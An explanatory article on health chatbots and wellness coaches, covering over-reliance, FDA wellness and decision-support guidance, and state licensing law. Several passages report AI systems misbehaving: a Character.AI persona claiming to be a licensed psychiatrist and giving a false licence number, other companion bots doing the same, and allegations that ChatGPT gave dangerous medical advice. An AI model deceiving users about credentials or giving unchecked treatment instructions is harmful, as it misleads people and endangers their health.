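# Health chatbots between coaching and diagnosis: how over-reliance on non-clinical advice can harm users

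## What is a health chatbot, and how does coaching differ from diagnosis?

A health chatbot is a conversational program, run on a large language model, that people use to ask about their health. The term covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as products sold only for health, often as a "coach" inside a fitness app. People ask them about exercise, diet, sleep and stress, and sometimes, in the same conversation, about a lump, a blood test or a drug. This mixture causes trouble because advice on habits and the diagnosis of disease require different information and safeguards, but a chatbot will give both in the same tone.

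Many people ask chatbots about their health, and the number is growing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health and wellness questions in January 2026, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million by July. These are the company's own counts, and they don't separate questions about protein from questions about chest pain. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In a May poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

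A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word fragment, and then trains it further on examples and ratings so that its output reads as a helpful answer. The training text includes medical textbooks, journal articles, patient leaflets and forum posts. The model writes a reply based on the question and any other text it is given, which may include search results, an uploaded file or a year of heart-rate readings. It uses the same process to produce a stretching routine and a list of possible causes of chest pain, so the developer has to build in any separation between the two.

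Developers do give their models extra training for health. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians gave feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years, and that their work shaped how urgently the models encourage people to see a clinician.

### What the products read, and what their makers say they are for

A general-purpose chatbot reads what the user types and uploads. In KFF's March poll, 41% of people who had used AI for health said they had given it personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*, that OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes Claude) both say people should not use their chatbots to diagnose medical conditions. The companies offer them for explaining test results, preparing for appointments and finding trends in records and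 app data.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, was a separate section of ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, MyFitnessPal and Peloton. OpenAI wrote that it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but in the same announcement listed explaining lab results and interpreting data from wearables among the tasks people need help with. OpenAI found that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the separate section. When it began a wider release to US adults on 23 July, it let ChatGPT use the connected information in any conversation, with ChatGPT asking permission first by default. ChatGPT can now consider a user's dietary restriction when suggesting a restaurant, or a recent injury when answering a question about weekend plans. OpenAI describes these features as "supporting, not replacing"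 professional care.

Coaches attached to wearables start with sensor data. Google says its Health Coach, which runs on its Gemini models and left its preview phase in May 2026, can read heart rate, breathing rate, skin temperature, blood oxygen, sleep stages, menstrual cycle logs, location and past conversations, along with medical records if the user has synced them. On its help page, Google tells users not to rely on the coach "for any medical purpose" and warns that it cannot assess photos of symptoms. It also suggests asking the coach, "What's my resting heart rate trend in the past year?" The help page is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, in which Google likened the coach to a top performer's team of a fitness trainer, a "medical expert", a nutritionist and a sleep coach.

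WHOOP, which sells a fitness band, offers an AI coach that draws on the wearer's biometric data and journal entries. The company says the coach is for "informational and wellness" purposes and does not substitute for professional diagnosis or treatment. The coach ran on GPT-4, a general-purpose model, according to OpenAI's *WHOOP*, an account of the product for prospective customers.

People still ask AI medical questions. In KFF's March poll, 27% of all adults had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, 19% to understand a test, lab result or diagnosis, 19% to understand or compare treatments, and 16% to help decide whether to seek care.

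### Coaching, diagnosis, triage and treatment advice

Wellness coaching helps people with habits such as exercise, diet, sleep and stress management, but does not identify or treat disease. A coach claims only that the person wants to change something and that a given change is reasonable for someone like them. To do this, the coach needs to know the person's goals, routine and limits, and to check in on progress.

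Human health coaches work within narrower limits than software companies set for their chatbots. NBHWC's *Scope of Practice* (2026), from the US board for health and wellness coaches, describes the coach as an "accountability partner, not director". A coach working alone may not diagnose, interpret medical data, recommend supplements, create meal plans, or prescribe treatment or exercise. Coaches may support a clinician's treatment plan when they work under that clinician's licence. Google's coach suggests meal plans, sets workouts and summarises medical records, so by this standard it was already outside coaching at launch. This does not make its meal plans dangerous, but users can learn very little about the product's limits from the word "coach".

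Diagnosis means identifying the condition that explains a particular person's symptoms or test results. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes four ways clinicians gather information: they take a history, examine the patient, order tests, and refer to or consult colleagues. From this they form a working diagnosis, which may be one condition or a list of candidates. They should tell the patient how uncertain it is and revise it as results arrive. They can start treatment before they are certain, and the patient's response provides further evidence.

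Doctors' diagnoses are provisional, so a chatbot's reply can still be a diagnosis even when it is hedged. A doctor giving a working diagnosis might also say, "This is probably your thyroid." But the chatbot lacks the rest of the diagnostic process. It may have much of the user's history, and even some old test results if it is connected to their records, but it cannot feel a neck or listen to a heart, and often nobody checks two weeks later whether it was right.

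Triage is a decision about how urgently a person needs care and from whom. It can be correct without a diagnosis. For example, a nurse can rightly send a man with crushing chest pain to an emergency department before knowing whether the cause is his heart. The nurse does need to look for red flags, which are symptoms or findings that call for prompt medical assessment whatever the likely cause. Advice that is less urgent than the case needs is called under-triage, and advice that is more urgent is called over-triage.

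Treatment advice is advice to start, stop or change something, such as a drug or its dose, to treat a condition. It assumes some diagnosis. It also requires facts that the diagnosis may not have required, such as allergies, pregnancy and other medicines, and then follow-up to see whether the treatment is helping or doing harm.

In a clinic, someone is also responsible for these decisions. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, argue that consumer chatbots spread responsibility across developers, deployers and health institutions, which makes it hard to assign to anyone. They argue that the chatbots' warm language nevertheless leads users to expect that someone is taking responsibility.

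### One question, five replies

Suppose a user tells the coach in a fitness app that their resting heart rate has been 12 beats a minute higher for two weeks and that they are tired. The coach might reply in any of these ways:

1. General information: "Resting heart rate goes up and down. Stress, alcohol, a cold or a hard block of training can all raise it for a while."
2. A habit suggestion: "Take four easy days, get to bed by eleven, leave out alcohol, and see whether the number comes down."
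3. A reading of the data: "Your resting rate has averaged 74 over the past 14 nights, against 62 in the three months before. That is well above your usual range. Your body is not recovering."
4. A named condition: "A rise like this, together with tiredness, suggests an overactive thyroid."
5. A treatment instruction: "Your records list propranolol. Take it every morning until your resting rate is back in the low sixties."

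The general information would be just as true for another user, and it is well supported. Nuffield Health, a British healthcare charity, lists stress, infection, caffeine, alcohol and dehydration among the everyday causes of a fast heart rate. *Changes in Physical Activity, Heart Rate, and Sleep Measured by Activity Trackers* (2025) reports a one-night rise in heart rate across 34 countries on 31 December, probably from late parties and drink. But Nuffield Health's list also includes anaemia, an overactive thyroid and heart disease, so general information can mislead if it stops at the everyday causes.

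Recommending four easy days and an early bedtime is ordinary coaching. But "see whether the number comes down" implies that it is safe to wait. That is a triage judgment, and the coach has made it without asking about chest pain, breathlessness or fainting.

Naming the thyroid as the cause is diagnosis, though the guess is plausible. *Clinical Feasibility of Monitoring Resting Heart Rate Using a Wearable Activity Tracker* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) followed 28 patients with thyrotoxicosis (too much thyroid hormone in the blood) and 10 healthy people. A rise of about 11 beats a minute was associated with 3.8 times the odds of thyrotoxicosis, and fatigue is one of its symptoms. *Thyroid function tests and resting heart rate in Graves’ disease* (Egger, Riedmann and colleagues, 2026) gave Fitbits to 30 patients with the most common cause of an overactive thyroid. Their resting heart rate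 averaged 7.2 beats a minute higher when they had too much thyroid hormone than when their thyroid function was normal. Only two of the 18 patients with readings in both states had a gap of more than 12 beats, so our user's rise is large even compared with those of people who have the disease. But one patient's rate was slightly lower when the thyroid was overactive. Doctors had also already diagnosed nearly all the people in these studies, so the results show how well a wristband tracks known thyroid disease, not how likely a tired person with a faster pulse is to have it. A blood test is needed to find out whether that person does.

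The propranolol instruction relies on the guess as if it were confirmed. Propranolol is a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and Egger and colleagues cite an estimate that beta-blockers may lower resting heart rate by about 11 beats a minute. The drug could therefore hide nearly all of the 12-beat rise while the cause continued. Nobody has asked about asthma, which can make propranolol dangerous. The record may also be out of date, since OpenAI warns that a medication may remain listed after a person has stopped taking it. A doctor might prescribe the same drug to this user, since Lee and colleagues describe beta-blockers as standard treatment for the symptoms of thyrotoxicosis, but the doctor would check the blood test first and see the patient again afterwards.

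The interpretation of the data is the hard part to classify. Most of it is arithmetic on the user's own numbers. Karow (2026), writing about a dispute between the US Food and Drug Administration and WHOOP over blood pressure readings, distinguishes "higher", which compares people with their own baseline, from "high", which suggests a comparison with a clinical threshold. By that test, a resting heart rate of 74 compared with a baseline of 62 is wellness information. A rate of 74 is also within the usual resting range of around 60 to 100 given by Hackensack Meridian Health (2022), a US hospital network that advises a medical check above 100.

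But the user also mentioned being tired, and "your body is not recovering" offers an explanation for that. Explaining a particular person's symptom is most of what diagnosis is. Because the reply names no disease, the maker can still call it coaching. A keen runner will probably take it to mean overtraining, and some sports scientists would agree. *Preventing chronic fatigue in Czech young athletes* describes a training app that counts a resting heart rate more than 10 beats above normal as a risk. It bases this cut-off on the researchers' own experience and acknowledges that there is no consensus on the matter. The same heart rate can therefore be a training signal in one setting and a sign of thyroid disease in another, and the wristband's reading is not enough to distinguish them.

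It is reasonable to treat the two averages and their comparison as coaching, and the sentence about recovery as an unnamed diagnosis. Others would draw the line elsewhere. NBHWC would bar a human coach working alone from giving any of the reply if a wristband's heart rate counts as medical data. Regulators look largely at intended use, meaning the purpose that the maker's claims and design give the product.

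None of the five replies includes what is probably the most useful advice, which is to see a doctor. Ali Moosvi, a cardiologist quoted by Hackensack Meridian Health, gives that advice to people whose hearts keep pounding without a simple explanation. Two weeks of a raised heart rate with tiredness deserves similar caution. A coach can recommend seeing a doctor without naming any disease.

### Over-reliance

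Over-reliance means following a chatbot's advice when it is wrong, or using the chatbot in place of care that the person needs. It has little to do with how often someone uses the chatbot. A runner can consult a coaching chatbot every morning without over-relying on it, as long as they book a blood test when their tiredness persists. Someone who asks only once has over-relied on it if they read "your body is not recovering" and rest for three months while a thyroid condition goes untreated.

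Acting on good advice without checking it is not over-reliance, but the habit of not checking leaves people exposed when later advice is bad. Liu and Liu call this habit automation bias and define it as "uncritical deference to algorithmic outputs over independent verification". They also point out that a reassuring chatbot answer may delay an important assessment, while an alarming one may send a healthy person to a clinic unnecessarily.

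This makes over-reliance hard to measure. In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The rest will include both people who wanted help with their squat form and people who needed a doctor, and the poll does not separate the two groups.

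## Where does the law put the line between wellness advice and medical advice?

US law draws the line in two places. Federal law determines whether a product is a medical device, based mostly on what its maker intends it to do. State law determines who may practise medicine, based on what a person or company does and claims to be. A health chatbot could comply with one and still violate the other.

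### When software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA's guidance on wellness products, sets out the statutory definition. A device is an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends to be used to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, ease, treat or prevent a disease. The definition also covers anything "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The maker of a device may have to register it, get the FDA's permission before selling it, and report injuries afterwards.

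Read literally, the last part of the definition would cover an app that helps people sleep, but Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software is not a device if it is both intended by its maker "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. A sleep coach that suggests a regular bedtime meets both conditions, but one that tells a snoring user they probably have sleep apnoea does not, because its advice is related to diagnosis.

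The legal line depends mostly on a product's intended use, and the FDA doesn't have to accept the maker's account of what that is. Under its regulations, the agency looks for "objective intent", which it can find in the company's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

### The general wellness guidance of January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2019 guidance on general wellness products, its category for low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Guidance is not binding law, but it describes how the agency plans to use its powers. In the new guidance, the agency wrote that it "does not intend to examine" these products to determine whether they are medical devices.

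To qualify, a product must have a wellness purpose and pose a low risk. Wellness purposes include weight management, fitness, relaxation and sleep. A maker can mention a chronic disease only by claiming that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and only if the link between the habit and the disease is generally accepted. One FDA example is software that coaches breathing techniques that may help people live well with migraine. A product that claims to treat an anxiety disorder does not qualify.

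The FDA's risk test fits chatbots badly. The agency asks whether a product pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without specific controls. A chatbot does none of these things, and the harm it can do comes from its replies. In an example about exercise-tracking software, the FDA acknowledges that the software may be inaccurate but does not count that as a safety risk when the developer makes no disease claims. It also warns that falling under its wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

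The larger change concerns sensors. The FDA may now treat a wearable that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation as a wellness product, if the maker intends the numbers "solely for wellness uses" and the product meets six conditions:

- It is non-invasive and not an implant.
- Its technology poses no safety risk that would call for specific regulatory controls.
- The maker does not intend it to diagnose, prevent or treat disease.
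- The maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- Its claims, functions and outputs do not "prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management".
- It does not show values that "mimic those used clinically" unless testing or published research supports them.

A wristband that estimates blood pressure with a light sensor and shows it beside sleep and pulse can qualify as a wellness product if the maker has validated the values. A glucose sensor with microneedles cannot qualify because the needles pierce the skin, even if the company sells it only to people curious about food and tells diabetics not to use it. Blood pressure cuffs, fingerstick meters and continuous glucose monitors are still medical devices. Any product whose readings the maker intends for treatment decisions, such as the dose of a drug, is also a medical device.

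The FDA also limits what a wellness product may tell a user about seeing a doctor. When a reading falls outside the range appropriate for wellness use, the product can notify the user that evaluation by a professional "may be helpful". The notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, give a clinical threshold or recommend a treatment, and it must not be part of ongoing alerts for managing a disease.

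The tired user in the previous section had a resting heart rate of 74 beats a minute, up from an average of 62. The coach can point out this rise, since the FDA allows wellness products to discuss trends and baselines. It can probably add "your body is not recovering", because the agency lists recovery among the permitted wellness topics. It would go outside the policy if it named the thyroid or recommended propranolol. The coach could still suggest seeing a doctor, but it could not say that an overactive thyroid is one reason to go, which might be what persuades the user to book. The FDA presumably wants to stop wellness products from presenting guesses as diagnoses. But the rule is hard to defend on safety grounds if it allows a vague explanation for tiredness and forbids a specific reason to get a blood test.

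Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns of "a few ambiguities" that may make the policy hard to apply. One is visible in the guidance itself, which lets makers mention type 2 diabetes in the approved phrases but elsewhere excludes products whose labelling or interface contains "references to specific diseases". The guidance also does not mention chatbots. Unlike a blood pressure gauge, which displays what its designer chose, a chatbot might give the same user any of the five replies on different days. The FDA considers a product's "functionality" as well as its advertising, but it has not explained how often a coaching chatbot would have to name a disease for that to count as one of its functions.

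### Software for doctors and software for patients

The FDA issued a second guidance document on 6 January, covering clinical decision support, which is software that helps someone make a medical decision. It replaced the document on 29 January. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the current version. Congress also excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, on four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a stream of glucose readings. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines. It must support or give recommendations to a health care professional, and it must let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

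Congress limited the exclusion to software for clinicians because they can catch the software's mistakes. A doctor who can see why a program recommends a drug may notice that the drug is wrong for the patient, but most patients wouldn't. The FDA links this concern to automation bias, which can lead people to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them to. The agency thinks the bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, so it denies the exclusion to software for time-critical decisions even when the user is a doctor.

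The same sentence can therefore have a different legal status depending on who reads it. One of the FDA's examples of software that can fall outside device regulation warns clinicians against prescribing a non-selective beta-blocker, such as propranolol, to a patient with asthma. If the software gave its recommendations to the patient instead, it would meet the definition of a device, because the FDA applies that definition to all software that makes such recommendations "to patients or caregivers".

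The January revision widened this gap. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change to the condition about recommendations perhaps the most significant, "but also a bit confusing". In 2022 the FDA said clearly that software failed the condition if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options. It now says it will not enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

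The FDA does not always act on software that meets the definition. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's summary of the guidance, notes that existing policies still cover software for patients, and some of those policies are lenient. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against symptom checkers that use a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional. It generally takes the same approach to software that helps people manage a disease without providing "specific treatment or treatment suggestions".

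A chatbot that gave the tired user several possible causes, including thyroid problems, and recommended seeing a doctor would closely resemble these symptom checkers. It is less clear whether an open-ended conversation counts as a checklist. An instruction to take propranolol every morning is clearly a treatment suggestion, and none of these policies covers it.

### WHOOP's blood pressure estimates

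The FDA's dispute with WHOOP, the fitness-band company, shows how the agency applies intended use. WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates a user's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, after the user has calibrated it once with an ordinary cuff. The company had not asked for FDA clearance, and in May and June 2025 it argued to the agency that the feature fell under the healthy-lifestyle exclusion.

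The FDA rejected that argument in a warning letter on 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). It wrote that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", whatever the company calls it. It also cited WHOOP's advertising of "medical-grade health & performance insights" and the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge, which indicated a target range. WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh this design, and the FDA pointed to evidence that people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

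The agency also gave a medical reason. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure, who might then delay treatment. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so the patient might have no other sign of the problem. The error could also mislead a doctor into attributing a high reading in the clinic to nerves.

WHOOP refused to disable the feature, Bloomberg Law reported in August 2025 in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*. In its public defence, quoted in SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, WHOOP compared the feature to tracking breathing rate and wrote that it was "not to diagnose or treat any condition". The company had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. Some lawyers also thought the FDA had gone too far. In *Blood Pressure Rising*,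 Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called its approach aggressive and noted that the US health secretary had told Congress weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

Less than six months after the warning, the FDA issued the new wellness guidance. It had written in the 2025 letter that estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function", but the 2026 guidance includes a wristband that measures sleep, pulse and blood pressure among its examples of low-risk wellness products. On 17 June 2026, the FDA closed the case with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). The agency cited changes to the product and its labelling, as well as the new guidance, and wrote that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified".

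Will Ahmed, WHOOP's chief executive, called this "a major development", but it was a limited win because the FDA did not concede that the feature had never been a device, and it limited the letter to this version. The new condition that makers validate clinical-looking values partly addresses the agency's earlier worry about false readings, but it does not address the people who were using a wellness feature to monitor a disease.

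### Practising medicine without a licence

Device law governs products, but US states have also long had licensing laws that reserve the practice of medicine for people with a medical licence. California's Business and Professions Code, for example, forbids anyone without a licence from diagnosing, treating or prescribing for a physical or mental condition, and from presenting themselves as practising medicine. Practising medicine without a licence and pretending to be a doctor are therefore separate violations, and most of the recent action against chatbots concerns the pretence.

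In January 2025 California's attorney general advised companies that AI cannot practise medicine in the state. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), this is because only humans can hold a medical licence there and the state bars corporations from practising medicine. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits AI developers and deployers from using titles or phrases, in advertising or in the product, that imply that advice comes from a licensed human professional. A chatbot called "Dr Heart" could break this law even if its advice about walking were sound. Attributing a user's symptoms to thyroid disease would not break AB 489 if the chatbot described itself as software, although the older ban on unlicensed diagnosis might still apply.

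Illinois went further for mental health in August 2025, when it barred anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, whether or not the chatbot pretends to be human. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. The law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, but exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Stress management is a standard wellness purpose under the FDA's guidance, so a stress-coaching chatbot could clearly fit federal policy and still risk violating Illinois law. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 2026.

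Pennsylvania has taken the licensing theory to court. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, accuses Character Technologies of practising medicine unlawfully. The company runs Character.AI, a site where users create characters and talk to them. According to the petition, a state investigator searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired, and Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. Asked whether she could assess if medication might help, she replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." She also said she was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a licence number that the state says is not valid.

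Users had interacted with Emilie, a Character.AI chatbot, about 45,500 times by mid-April. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, the state can seek an order against unlicensed practice without showing that any of those users was harmed. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reported that the state wants the court to stop the conduct immediately. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes the case as the first that state regulators have brought against a chatbot developer for unlicensed practice. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist prompted them.

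The case against Emilie is fairly easy because of the false licence. It is harder to say whether a general-purpose chatbot practises medicine when it names a disease or sets a dose without claiming to be a doctor. Private plaintiffs are testing this by accusing ChatGPT of unlicensed practice in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) and in a suit described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

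If courts fully accepted the plaintiffs' theory, a company couldn't get its chatbot a licence, since only humans qualify, and it couldn't defend itself by showing that the chatbot's advice was accurate. The theory might even reach the symptom checkers that the FDA has decided to leave alone. Courts could avoid that result by treating a list of possible causes as information and a personal treatment plan as practising medicine, which is roughly where the FDA's enforcement policies already draw the line.

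### The states' suits against OpenAI

States can also avoid both questions by suing for deception. Florida was the first to do so, in June 2026. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks.

On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts under consumer-protection law: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Associated Press). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, and that it wanted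 to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

Medical advice is only one part of these cases, and much of the rest concerns children. The cases matter here because a state can argue that a company misled its customers without the state first having to prove that the chatbot is a medical device or practises medicine. The suits were less than two months old in early December, and their claims are allegations.

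### Can a disclaimer keep a chatbot outside the rules?

Critics of device law mainly object that a company can label a product "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Health, and then let millions of people consult it as they would a doctor.

This complaint is wrong about US law. The FDA dismissed WHOOP's disclaimers because the product's design contradicted them, and under its 2026 guidance the agency still considers a product's interface and functions as well as its label. The complaint is much stronger as a description of what happens in practice. WHOOP kept offering its feature for months after a direct warning, and the case ended once the company had modified the product and the agency had relaxed its policy. The FDA has also promised not to examine low-risk wellness products, so it is unlikely to discover which of them have begun to diagnose people.

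The FDA's case is weaker still against a general-purpose chatbot, because its maker can say it built the product for everything. OpenAI publishes figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about their health, so it can hardly claim not to know about this use. The FDA could treat those figures as part of the circumstances of distribution, but it is unclear how much they would count against an explicit statement that the product is not for diagnosis.

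European law depends even more on how the manufacturer describes its product. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product's "intended purpose" is the use that the manufacturer describes in its labelling, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The regulation's preamble excludes lifestyle and well-being software, as well as general-purpose software, even when people use it in health care. A company cannot advertise a product as a diagnostic tool and then deny that purpose in the small print. But a company that avoids medical claims in all its materials has a better argument in Europe that its product is not a medical device than it would have against an agency that also cites design and actual use.

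The usual objection to device rules is that they would keep useful information from people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. It was responding to a discussion paper that the FDA (2026) published on 18 August about devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The Chamber supports the paper's proposal to judge a device by how independently it acts and how much damage a wrong output could do, but it wants the FDA to leave alone software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, counted hundreds of comments by early November. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*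 reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, a matter that states have traditionally handled through licensing.

The Chamber's worry is reasonable for general information, since few people would benefit if a chatbot needed federal approval to explain what the thyroid does. But the FDA's treatment of symptom checkers shows that it can classify a product as a device and still leave it on the market, so regulators have options besides a disclaimer or a ban. The case for lenience is weakest when a chatbot tells a particular person to start, stop or change a drug, because the instruction can do serious harm and no clinician has checked it.

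The wellness policy, which Ahmed welcomed for its "greater clarity", contains the clearest example of a rule that keeps useful information from users. To stay outside device regulation, a coach may suggest seeing a doctor but must not name the disease the doctor should look for.

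## Why does a coaching conversation turn into diagnosis?

Device law classifies a product by what it does, but a chatbot can change what it does from one reply to the next. A user might ask how to sleep better and mention waking with headaches, and ten minutes later the chatbot has named a probable disease and made a suggestion about their tablets. Drift is this shift during a conversation from coaching or general information to diagnosis or treatment advice. Users cause some of it by asking medical questions. The rest comes from how developers build chatbots, and researchers have tested some of those causes much better than others.

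### One model for both jobs

Most human fitness coaches don't know enough medicine to diagnose anyone. A language model isn't limited in the same way, so the developer has to set any boundary between coaching and medicine through training, instructions or separate software.

Users' questions can also mix coaching with medical matters. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system built at Google. The researchers grouped 1,370 questions from sources including Google Search, Gemini and the Fitbit forum into four kinds: general health knowledge, the user's own data, wellness advice, and symptoms. Their examples range from what time to go to bed to what might explain vomiting blood. They classed a question about which habits had most affected the user's blood pressure as wellness advice, although a good answer might depend on whether that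 person takes blood pressure medicine. They also note that one conversation can contain several kinds of question.

### What OpenAI tells its models and its customers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still calls it the "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version says that on medical, legal and financial topics, the model should inform the user "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional" and add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to seek qualified help, or both.

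OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing) breaks the rule. The approved reply says such dizziness is "typically the result of orthostatic hypotension", lists some common causes, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe.

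The approved reply still names the most likely explanation for this person's symptom, which is close to what a doctor would call a working diagnosis. OpenAI's rule therefore limits how certain the model sounds more than it limits the model's role. That is sensible for a general-purpose chatbot, since the dizzy user learns something useful and gets a reason to see a doctor. The rule is a poor fit for a wellness app, because an app that follows it could still fall outside the FDA's wellness policy by naming a disease.

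OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override, through system, developer and user levels, down to guidelines that context alone can override. The default rule on medical advice is at developer level, so a company that builds an app on the model can tighten or remove it, but a user who types "stop hedging and just tell me what I've got" should not be able to.

Under an additional user-level default for mental health, the model should avoid "providing diagnoses, or recommending specific treatments or medication", but users can explicitly override this. The developer-level rule against definitive advice would presumably still apply to users who do, but the overlap could make replies inconsistent. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

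OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, separately forbid customers from "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials or automate high-stakes medical actions without human review.

The earlier wording was broader. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a ban on using the services for "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", with legal and medical advice as examples. Read literally, the ban could have covered a person asking about their own rash. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that rumours spread in 2025 that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. Karan Singhal,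 OpenAI's head of medical AI, replied that it had never been a substitute for professional advice but could still help people understand medical topics.

A developer of a coaching app can therefore turn off the model's caution about medical advice, but has agreed not to sell an app that gives such advice without a licensed professional involved. The model cannot check whether one is involved, so this safeguard depends on the developer's honesty and OpenAI's enforcement. The policies apply to people who use OpenAI's services and do not determine what ChatGPT itself may tell someone.

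### Personal advice requires interpretation

Unlike general advice, such as keeping a regular bedtime, advice for one person depends on facts about that person, and someone or something has to decide what those facts mean.

Heydari and colleagues describe a user asking a system about their biggest sleep problem. The system replies that deep sleep makes up about 12.7% of the user's sleep, below a recommended 20–25%, and that their readiness score averages 48.9, against an ideal of 70–100. It says the two are "likely related" and asks about bedtime habits. As in the heart-rate example, the system goes beyond calculating figures to interpreting them, by comparing them with a norm and suggesting a causal link. This is still recognisable as coaching, but if the user had mentioned waking up gasping, the same steps could easily have led the system to suggest sleep apnoea.

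A coach can't always avoid diagnosis by being vague. Another of the researchers' examples is the question, "Is a blood pressure of 137 over 83 fine?" Answering yes may falsely reassure the user, and answering no suggests hypertension. The coach can decline to judge the number, but that leaves the user without an answer to a question the product itself may have prompted by displaying the reading.

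### More questions, then a plan

Asking for detail is useful in both coaching and medicine. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, OpenAI counts recognising when more context is needed as part of a good health answer. Users also have a reason to provide it. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a study of an exercise-coaching app, cites earlier research on WHOOP's coach that found a "give and take" in which users had to provide enough context before the coach could offer meaningful insight. The app in *Bloom* asks about motivation, time constraints and life circumstances, because a plan that ignores these is unlikely to work.

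When a coaching chatbot asks how someone has been feeling, the person may mention chest tightness. The chatbot then has to refer the person to a doctor, ignore the symptom or interpret it.

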